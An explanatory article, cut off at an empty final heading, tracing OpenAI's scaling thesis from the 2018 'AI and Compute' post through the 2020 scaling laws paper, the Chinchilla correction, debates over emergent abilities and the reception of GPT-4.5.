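# OpenAI's scaling thesis: "AI and Compute" (2018) and the 2020 scaling laws paper

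## The bet on scale and the 2018 measurement of training compute

The scaling thesis is the claim that AI systems become predictably more capable when developers increase computing power, model size and training data together. OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, adopted the thesis early as a guide to research and argued for it in two documents. The blog post *AI and Compute* (2018) described how fast the computing power used to train leading AI systems had grown. A January 2020 paper reported experiments on how additional computing power affects performance.

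Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. OpenAI measured it in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Model size usually means the number of parameters (N), the values that training adjusts, and a language model's dataset size usually means the number of tokens (D), the pieces of text it trains on.

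Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to reason, follow instructions and do tasks, using methods that include reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Researchers track pretraining by the loss, or log-perplexity, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token of unseen text. They look for a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. A split of compute between model size and data is compute-optimal when it gives the lowest loss for the total compute used.

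The thesis had advocates inside OpenAI well before 2020. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist, had co-written the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that popularised deep learning. Dario Amodei, a research leader there who later co-founded Anthropic, told Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that he had noticed the effect of scale soon after joining the Chinese company Baidu in late 2014. In 2017 he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The hypothesis, as he described it to Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), was that clever new techniques matter little compared with a few basic things: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and numerical stability. These are the recollections of a founder whose company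 depends on the hypothesis. He also recalled thinking in 2019 that it had only a 50 percent chance of being right.

The best-known general argument for scale came from outside OpenAI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first built human knowledge of the subject into their programs, but programs that used search or learning on a much larger scale eventually outperformed them. Sutton's claim is looser than the scaling thesis because it ranks methods over the long run without specifying how much ability improves with compute. It also relies on computation getting cheaper, whereas the growth that OpenAI had measured a year earlier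 came mostly from people buying more of it. Sutton does not endorse everything the essay has been used to justify, and according to Patel he is sceptical of large language models.

### Counting the operations

Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez, who wrote the 2018 post, named three drivers of AI progress: better algorithms, data and compute. They chose to measure compute because the other two are hard to track. They counted the operations used to train a single model, which they considered the number "most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are". The speed of a single chip would not have reflected the use of many chips at once, and the capacity of the biggest data centre would have overstated what any one model could use, because both hardware and algorithms limit how far developers can spread a training run across chips.

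They estimated it in two ways. Where a paper described its network fully, they counted the operations directly. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million images, went through them 90 times, and needed about 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image. Each multiply-add is two operations, and a factor of three covers the forward pass through the network together with the backward pass that adjusts it:

1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

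Where the details were missing, they multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, the fraction of rated speed that a chip reaches in practice. They usually took 33% for graphics processors (GPUs), on the basis of their own experience. AlexNet ran on two GPUs for five to six days:

2 × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

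The printed factors in the first calculation multiply to about 0.0056. The difference from the printed result is due to rounding and doesn't matter, because the estimates in "AI and Compute" were meant to be accurate only within a factor of two or three. The methods agree less closely for a 2016-era project that searched automatically for network designs, where they give 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. The estimate for a machine translation system includes a factor of about 32, a compromise between two guesses about the system's data.

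From AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Google's DeepMind published in 2017, training compute grew more than 300,000-fold. OpenAI put the doubling time at 3.4 months, or roughly a factor of ten each year (more precisely, 11.5). These figures are consistent, since 300,000-fold growth is about 18.2 doublings, which would take about 62 months at that rate, close to the actual interval between the two systems. Even a threefold error in the compute estimate at one end of the series would change the doubling time only to about 3.1 or 3.7 months.

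The choice of systems is a bigger worry. OpenAI plotted well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate it, so the trend line describes the projects that used the most compute. OpenAI acknowledged that other important results had needed very little, including the Adam optimiser (under 0.0007 petaflop/s-days), generative adversarial networks (under 0.006) and the transformer (0.089). The transformer, the network design on which later large language models were built, originally took about one twenty-thousandth of the compute of AlphaGo Zero to train.

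A 2019 addendum extended the data back to the perceptron of 1959. Until 2012, the compute used in headline results had doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law for chips. The older estimates are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Even so, OpenAI saw little sign in them of the booms and "winters" of AI funding. It attributed the faster growth after 2012 mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

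The post closed by arguing that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains in capability made it critical to start addressing safety and malicious use at once. OpenAI conceded that a past trend is not enough to predict how long it will last or what will happen while it continues. But the argument requires only that growth might continue, so it holds even if the forecast is considerably wrong.

### Who could pay for it

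OpenAI judged that "absolute limits remain far away" because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, while the largest training runs used machines costing single-digit millions of dollars. However, if training compute grows tenfold a year, the hardware cost of a run would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion in a little over five years unless chips get much cheaper.

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated how long the trend could continue. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure in the post's original wording, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves. With the price of computation falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. From there, a technology company willing to spend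 $20 billion on one experiment could sustain the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years, and a US government willing to spend 1% of GDP, about $200 billion, could sustain it for five or six. Specialised chips a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. Carey therefore gave a range of 3.5 to 10 years as an upper bound.

Carey also calculated that the trend would pass 7 million petaflop/s-days within about 3.5 years. That was a median estimate of the compute needed to simulate a human brain from birth to age eighteen. He treated it as a rough milestone for human-level AI, provided that the learning algorithm was as efficient as the brain's. Under all of his assumptions, simulating the evolution of nervous systems was still decades away.

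The trend broke long before developers ran out of money to continue it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model and the most compute-intensive system of that year, took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, only about twice the 1,860 that Carey gives for AlphaGo Zero. Lohn and Musser (2022) wrote in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that training GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told a congressional committee in 2018 that the company expected the trend to continue for five years.

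Lohn and Musser nonetheless extended the old trendline. At constant prices, the largest training run would cost more than the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than the whole US GDP by June 2026. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the second date would slip only to May 2027. The next limit they considered was chip supply. By the end of 2025, a single model on the trendline would have needed every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. The last limit was engineering, since the largest models no longer fit on one processor and traffic between processors slows training down. They discussed energy only in an endnote, where they gave a figure of 552 tons of CO2 equivalent for GPT-3's training and warned against overstating its importance.

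They were right that tenfold growth could not continue. They also expected progress to shift away from scale and towards better algorithms and narrower applications, but later measurements contradicted this.

### Measuring again

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, studied 123 milestone systems, compared with OpenAI's 15, and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. Over the years OpenAI covered, their larger dataset gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result. They attribute the faster growth in those years to the mixing of two groups of systems. In late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, large companies started to train models with about a hundred times the compute of ordinary research systems. A single trend line that starts among the ordinary systems and ends among the much larger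 ones is steeper than the line through either group over the longer period.

| Measured by | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Headline results, 1959–2012 | about 2 years | 1.4-fold |
| OpenAI | 15 compute-heavy results, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 milestone systems, 2010–2022 | 5.6 months | 4.4-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale systems, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
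| Epoch AI | Leading language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

Sevilla and colleagues say they are not confident in their split of the systems into two groups, which they made by intuition and justified afterwards with a statistical threshold. The estimated growth rates also depend heavily on AlphaGo Zero, which used an exceptional amount of compute for its date. It steepens the trend in OpenAI's series, where it comes last, and flattens the trend in the large-scale series, where it comes early. Extrapolating the ten-month doubling from 2022 would have underestimated later training compute.

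According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated on November 5, 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all, although Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. Compute has kept growing, as OpenAI expected, but more slowly than tenfold a year. Eight years of tenfold growth would have multiplied the compute of 2018 by 10^8, while eight years of fivefold growth would have multiplied it by about 390,000, which is 256 times less. The real increase since AlphaGo Zero is probably smaller still, because the record for training compute barely rose between 2017 and 2020.

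Most of the growth in training compute still comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar improves about 1.5-fold, which together produce roughly the observed fivefold growth. The trend is therefore exposed to the kind of limit Carey described, and Epoch AI's researchers have given several reasons to expect a slowdown.

One limit on this growth is time. Training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. A run that lasts too long is overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that runs stop being worthwhile beyond about nine months, a length they will reach around 2027 on the current trend. If run lengths stopped growing then and developers did nothing to compensate, annual growth in compute would fall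 from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could add more chips, but this also takes longer as projects grow. They can rent a few thousand GPUs almost immediately, while a very large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in scale adds a year between planning and use, so investors who want to see returns before committing again must wait longer.

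The third reason is that a laboratory's compute can grow faster than the world's only until the laboratory uses most of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. Once a laboratory reaches that point, fourfold growth would require capital spending, already near $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

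The dashboard still describes the trends as apparently "set to continue through 2030". The two positions are hard to reconcile, unless the laboratories' share of world compute lasts longer than it does in the more pessimistic scenarios.

### What the growth was buying

OpenAI measured compute, which is an input to AI progress, and presented its fast growth as a reason to prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities". Brockman used it to argue that artificial general intelligence might be near. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, pointed out that the same data support the opposite conclusion. Progress in a year is the growth in compute multiplied by the progress each increase produces. The amount of progress up to 2018 was already known, so if compute had been growing faster than people thought, each increase must have produced less than they thought. Someone who had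 assumed a two-year doubling, and then learned that it was 3.4 months, would have to spread the same progress over seven times as many doublings. Faster growth in compute also becomes unaffordable sooner.

Ben Garfinkel called this something like the default reading. When drug companies spend more and more on research to produce the same number of new drugs, people worry about the future of drug discovery. He suggested that one could treat AI differently by arguing that some threshold of compute, perhaps that of the human brain, is nearly sufficient for very capable systems, and that developers will reach it before growth stalls. He doubted that anyone could make every step of that argument convincing. The later measurements weaken his conclusion somewhat, since slower growth in compute implies a better return on each doubling and a trend that is easier to sustain.

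Better algorithms further complicate the accounting because they reduce the compute needed for a given result. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a May 2020 post by Hernandez and Tom Brown, measured this reduction. By 2019, matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. Cheaper hardware at the pace of Moore's law would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same period. Some algorithmic gains came faster. The transformer beat an earlier translation system three years later with 61 times less training compute.

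The 44-fold gain is a somewhat uncertain estimate. AlexNet's developers had trained it for longer than necessary, and the companion paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), calculates that training with 62 passes through the images instead of 90 would have cut the gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also had data on only a few tasks, and their method cannot measure the first appearance of an ability, which may matter more than reducing the compute an existing one requires.

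Still, growth in compute and gains in algorithmic efficiency multiply. If efficiency had improved everywhere at the rate measured for image recognition, the 300,000-fold growth in compute up to AlphaGo Zero would have been equivalent to a more than four-million-fold increase at 2012 efficiency. This supports Garfinkel's argument in that each unit of effective compute produced less progress than the raw figures imply, but weakens it in that efficiency gains will keep adding effective compute when budgets stop growing.

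It is impossible to tell from the historical record how much of the progress came from compute, because algorithms, datasets and budgets all changed over the same years. OpenAI's graph does not show performance, and a Go program and an image classifier have no common score to plot. OpenAI wrote in the post that within many domains more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", but did not include measurements of that relation. To measure it, researchers had to train many models of one kind and deliberately vary the compute, as OpenAI did with language models for its 2020 paper.

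## The 2020 experiments on loss and the experiments that corrected them

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained many transformers to measure the effect of additional compute, varying one factor at a time (*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, 2020). Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained them on samples of 22 million to 23 billion tokens from WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They also varied the shape of the network, the length of training and the batch size, which is the number of tokens a model processes between parameter updates. In each experiment, they mainly measured the loss on text held back from training.

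The closest forerunner they name is a 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and colleagues, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, which had examined how model size and data scale together. OpenAI's experiments added compute to the picture, counting operations much as in the AlexNet estimate. Each parameter takes part in about one multiply-add per token, so with the forward and backward passes together, training takes about 6N operations for each of the D tokens:

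C ≈ 6ND

In these experiments, N excludes the parameters in the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into numbers the network can process. Kaplan and colleagues excluded them because the trend was cleaner that way, and this choice later proved important.

### Three power laws

The loss followed a power law in each factor as long as the other two were not holding it back:

- Model size: L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076
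- Data: L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095
- Compute, in petaflop/s-days and used optimally: L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

The large constants depend on how the text is cut into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how fast the loss falls. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 6%. Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. At the fivefold yearly growth of recent years, developers would need more than eight years to increase compute that much.

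The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude with no sign of bending at the upper end, which is remarkable for a measurement in machine learning, but each increase in compute lowered the loss very little. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* treats the same graphs as evidence against building a strategy on scale, since each gain in quality needs exponentially more compute and better algorithms only lower the constant multiplier, by a factor of about three a year. Strictly, the 2020 law is polynomial, with the required compute rising as 1/L^20, where L is the loss, but at such a high power it differs little from an exponential in practice.

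A model's shape affected its loss much less than its size did. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model with a similar number of parameters. On books, Wikipedia and general web pages, loss was somewhat higher than on WebText2, but it fell in parallel as the models grew. These results made the laws useful for planning, because a developer could predict a large model's loss before settling the details of its design.

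### Big models and little data

Larger models also needed less data to reach the same loss, with the largest needing almost a hundred times less than the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with a fixed compute budget should train a very large model and stop early, when its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. This would achieve the same loss as the usual practice of training to within about 2% of that level, with 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less compute.

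"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) suggests that "big models may be more important than big data" and recommends increasing model size as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27, where C is the training compute. A developer with ten times the compute would therefore make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledges its weaknesses. The researchers had no theory that explained the laws, so they could not tell where the laws would stop holding. The fits were poor for the smallest datasets. The researchers also had not tried higher learning rates (larger adjustments to the parameters at each step) in runs that ended before convergence, although they recommended stopping before convergence.

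The laws also could not all hold indefinitely. If data grows with compute C only as C^0.27, the loss can fall no faster than about C^−0.03 under the data law, but the compute law predicts that it falls as C^−0.050. The two lines cross at roughly 10^4 petaflop/s-days, 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, with a loss of about 1.7 nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information). Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to fail at or before this point, and speculated that a model there might have extracted all the reliable information in text. Their estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but they considered the point many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained the same year, came within a factor of three of it in compute.

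GPT-3 broadly followed the advice. It had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times more than any model in the experiments, and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. For the same compute, the fitted formula gives an even larger model, of 300 to 500 billion parameters depending on the batch size. Other developers went further. Megatron-Turing NLG, a later model from Microsoft and Nvidia, was three times the size of GPT-3 and trained on slightly less text.

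### Chinchilla

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the measurement and got a different answer. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best allocation of compute in three ways.

The most direct method was to fix the compute budget. It used nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and trained models of many sizes at each one, giving the smaller models more tokens so that the total compute stayed the same. The final loss forms a valley when plotted against model size, because small models lack capacity and large ones are trained on too little text. The bottom of the valley is the best size for that budget, and it grew as C^0.49, where C is compute. Another method took the lowest loss at each level of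 compute across all the training curves, and gave an exponent of 0.50. The last fitted a formula to the final losses and gave 0.46. All three exponents are far from the 2020 paper's 0.73, and they imply that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the model should be about three times larger and trained on about three times as much text. In practice this came to about 20 tokens per parameter.

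The team tested the prediction on the compute budget of Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model with 280 billion parameters. The three methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for that budget. The team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects. On BIG-bench, a varied set of tasks, it averaged 65.1% against 54.4%. Because it was a quarter of Gopher's size, it also took much less compute to run.

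This was a real test, because the budget was almost 200 times the largest of the nine used in the fixed-budget experiments. It was not perfectly clean, because the two models used different optimisers, slightly different tokenisers and different mixes of the same data. With only two large runs to compare, Hoffmann and colleagues could show that 20 tokens per parameter is much better than one, but not that 20 is the best ratio.

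For GPT-3, the rule gives a very different model. If D = 20N, then C ≈ 6ND becomes C ≈ 120N². GPT-3's training took about 3.15 × 10^23 operations, so

N ≈ √(3.15 × 10^23 / 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters

and D ≈ 1 trillion tokens. The same calculation for other models of the period shows how far developers had gone towards size:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Same compute at 20 tokens per parameter |
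|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 51 billion parameters, 1.0 trillion tokens |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 65 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 85 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | unchanged |

The new rule also removes most of the contradiction in the 2020 paper. When data grows with the square root of compute, the data law allows the loss to fall as C^−0.048, close to the compute law's C^−0.050. The lines that had crossed near GPT-3's budget now run nearly parallel. The crossing seems to have come from the wrong allocation of compute rather than from a limit of language models.

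### Why the two results differed

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind thought the learning-rate schedule had helped to bias OpenAI's result towards larger models. OpenAI had planned nearly all its runs for the same length, about 130 billion tokens, with a learning rate that declined towards zero at the end. The loss partway through such a run is higher than the loss at the end of a shorter run whose learning rate has already come down. OpenAI's figures therefore understated what a model could achieve on less data.

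The explanation was plausible, but nobody had shown that a mismatched learning-rate schedule changes the best allocation of compute as well as raising the loss. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues analysed more than 900 training runs, first reproducing OpenAI's law on two datasets and then correcting its set-up. They traced the difference between OpenAI's and DeepMind's results to three other causes: the compute used by the network's last layer, the length of the warmup and the tuning of the optimiser at different scales. After they corrected these, their results agreed closely with DeepMind's, and they found that careful decay of the learning rate was not essential.

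The last layer converts the network's output into a probability for each of the 50,257 possible tokens, and OpenAI left it out when counting parameters and operations. This omission matters a great deal for small models but hardly at all for large ones. A network with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 0.4 million parameters by OpenAI's count, and another 6.4 million in its embedding table. In a network with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the table adds only about 5%. The second network is 3,750 times as large as the first by OpenAI's count, but only about 230 times as large when all parameters are included. Leaving out the table therefore makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

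A simulation gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap this explains. It uses the formula fitted to DeepMind's runs to generate training curves for models of the sizes OpenAI used, then finds the best model at each compute budget. The best size grows as C^0.51 when all parameters and operations are counted. If the embeddings are left out, the same curves give C^0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73.

The warmup, a period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises gradually, pushed the result in the same direction. OpenAI's lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens at the usual batch size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters should finish training after 200 million tokens, long before that warmup ended. At small compute budgets, even smaller models therefore seemed best because they could train for longer. This effect disappeared at large budgets,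 so OpenAI overestimated how quickly model size should grow with compute.

The dispute resumed in July 2026, when Diogo Almeida, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the original law had been wrong because of a bug. 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, a sensational Chinese news report on the post, attributes the error to the fixed training length and the learning-rate schedule. This is close to DeepMind's original explanation, but experiments by Porian and colleagues suggest that these were not the main cause. Whichever explanation is right, the error caused leading developers to spend about two years training models that were too large for their compute.

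### The floor under the loss

A pure power law also has the loss falling towards zero, which is impossible. Text is partly unpredictable, and even a perfect model could not always guess the next word. Kaplan and colleagues knew this but saw no levelling off in their data. Later in 2020 Tom Henighan and other OpenAI researchers added a constant to the law, to represent the part of the loss that no model can remove. They also found the same kind of relation for images, video and mathematical problems, as the overview *Scaling Laws* recounts. DeepMind's formula includes such a floor:

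L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest achievable loss, and the other terms are the loss added by a finite model and finite data. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* points out that ignoring E biases the exponents, because a curve that levels off above zero looks like one that falls more slowly.

The floor changes the earlier arithmetic. DeepMind estimated E at 1.69, so no amount of compute could halve a loss of 2.5. The distance to the floor falls as a power law, and halving that distance takes only about 50 to 90 times the compute, depending on which published exponents one uses. *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* plots the two laws together and finds them similar within a certain range but very different far beyond it. Data that fit both laws well are therefore little help in determining which is right at much larger scales. DeepMind's 1.69 is close to the crossing point of 1.7 in the 2020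 paper, but this may be a coincidence because the two teams used different text and different tokens.

### Errors in the correction

Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, partly reconstructed DeepMind's data, refitted the formula and found problems with the published fit. Its uncertainty range for the model-size exponent was 0.454 to 0.455, some seventy times narrower than the range from the fixed-budget method and implausibly narrow for a few hundred training runs. According to Epoch AI, the corrected fit agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind used for Chinchilla, but the published fit does not. DeepMind's team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early, as 新智元 explains. The correction strengthened DeepMind's main conclusion, although it undermined one of the three original arguments for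 it.

Small errors of this kind matter because the best ratio of data to model size is sensitive to the fitted numbers. At the optimum, shifting a little compute from size to data should leave the loss unchanged, which requires αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If α and β are equal, the ratio D/N is constant and equals (B/A)^(1/α). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that for α ≈ 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A. A 10% error in B/A would then move the ratio by about 30%. If α and β differ, the ratio changes with compute. With the original fit's α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, it would rise by about a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute.

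Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, found that such choices can change a study's conclusions, including the best number of tokens per parameter. They surveyed more than 50 scaling papers, of which 45 fitted a power law, and most left out details needed to reproduce the result. Lilian Weng, a former OpenAI researcher, calls scaling laws one of the most critical empirical findings in deep learning in her review *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026), but she gives a separate section to the "trickiness" of fitting them.

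### Loss survived, the allocation rule did not

The smooth relation between scale and loss has held up through all these corrections. It appeared in the 2020 experiments, the DeepMind runs and the 2024 reproduction, which used different data and training methods. One reason is that the loss is not very sensitive to a poor allocation of compute. OpenAI estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs only 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Developers could therefore follow the wrong rule and still see steady improvement with scale, which helps explain why the mistake took two years to find.

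The allocation rule, including the 20-to-1 ratio, has proved much less durable. It minimises the cost of training, but a company that serves a model to many users also pays for every answer, so a model smaller than the rule recommends can be the better choice, as Kaplan and colleagues had already noted. The rule also assumes an unlimited supply of fresh text. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) held the dataset fixed and trained models on it repeatedly. The best number of parameters then kept growing with compute. For 5 trillion tokens, 20 tokens per parameter means a model of 250 billion parameters, while their law calls for about 7,000 times as many at 10^29 operations, spread over several models whose predictions are combined. That figure is an extrapolation far beyond anything they trained, but their results clearly favour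 using more parameters when text is limited.

All of these laws describe the loss, not what a model can do. The loss is an average over billions of predictions, most of them easy, so a model could improve greatly at arithmetic without changing it much. In one comparison, Chinchilla had both a lower loss and better exam results, but this does not establish a law connecting the two. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues described the relationship between loss and ability as an open question. They compared the loss to economic growth, whose smooth total does not show the particular technologies behind it, and suspected that steady gains in prediction might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

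## What large models since 2020 show about loss and ability

Commercial models are a worse test of the scaling thesis than experiments, because developers change several things at once and seldom publish the compute. However, OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4, released in March 2023 as the successor to GPT-3, shortly after training began and without using any partial results. Its researchers fitted a power law with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, to the losses of smaller models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. According to OpenAI's technical report, GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

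This extrapolation went much further than the one DeepMind made from its fixed-budget experiments to Chinchilla. It worked because the small models and the large one shared a training method, so it supports the claim that loss is predictable only for models that share one. OpenAI published neither the compute nor the fitted constants, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's programming ability. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law in compute, and models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute were enough to forecast its score on most of the problems. The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On another task, judging whether a bet had been wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out, larger models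 had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the decline.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it. GPT-3's smaller versions could barely add three-digit numbers, but accuracy rose sharply once training compute passed about 2 × 10^22 operations. On the MMLU exam questions, models from several developers did no better than guessing at around 10^22 operations and far better at 3 to 5 × 10^23.

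Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. For example, if a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p^5. As p rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. When the three researchers gave GPT-3's arithmetic partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench appeared under two metrics that give no partial credit. They could also produce apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

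Wei and colleagues also warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress, so the two sides disagreed less about the data than about what matters. A program that adds correctly 3% of the time is useless, so the rise to 77% is a real change for its user. Schaeffer and his co-authors add a way to forecast scores, by finding a quantity that improves smoothly and calculating the score from it. This calculation is simple for addition but harder for multiple-choice tests, because the score also depends on how much probability a model gives to each wrong option, and that can rise along with the probability of the right one.

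By 2025 researchers were also predicting benchmark scores directly from the training budget, without first predicting the loss. When the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, the logarithm of accuracy again follows a simple power law on several common tests. Extended formulas cover other ratios and the benefit of sampling several answers to each question. The models behind these formulas had up to 17 billion parameters and trained on up to 350 billion tokens, so each used at most about a ninth of GPT-3's training compute. The formulas also cover only known tests, so they don't identify what other abilities a larger model will have.

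### GPT-4.5 and the claim that pretraining had stalled

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) distinguished two ways of scaling, a larger pretraining run and more training in reasoning, and presented GPT-4.5 as an example of the first. Its o-series models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, were examples of the second. The announcement compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's standard model, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

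| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and on factual knowledge by a wide margin. But a much smaller model with more reasoning training easily beat GPT-4.5 in mathematics and software repair, the areas that drew most attention at the time. GPT-4.5 was also so expensive to run that OpenAI was unsure at launch whether to keep offering it to developers. Many observers concluded that pretraining had reached diminishing returns. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disagreed. The Decoder reported that he called GPT-4.5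 "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm" and said it performed as expected for the next order of magnitude.

Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, became the best-known person to argue that the era of scaling was ending. In December 2024 he said that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would by itself transform what models can do. This view suited his company, which had far less compute than OpenAI, but he had also been one of the earliest believers in scale.

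None of these arguments relied on loss figures for the models. Benchmark scores combine the effects of pretraining and post-training, so they could not show which of the two had slowed.

### OpenAI's loss record

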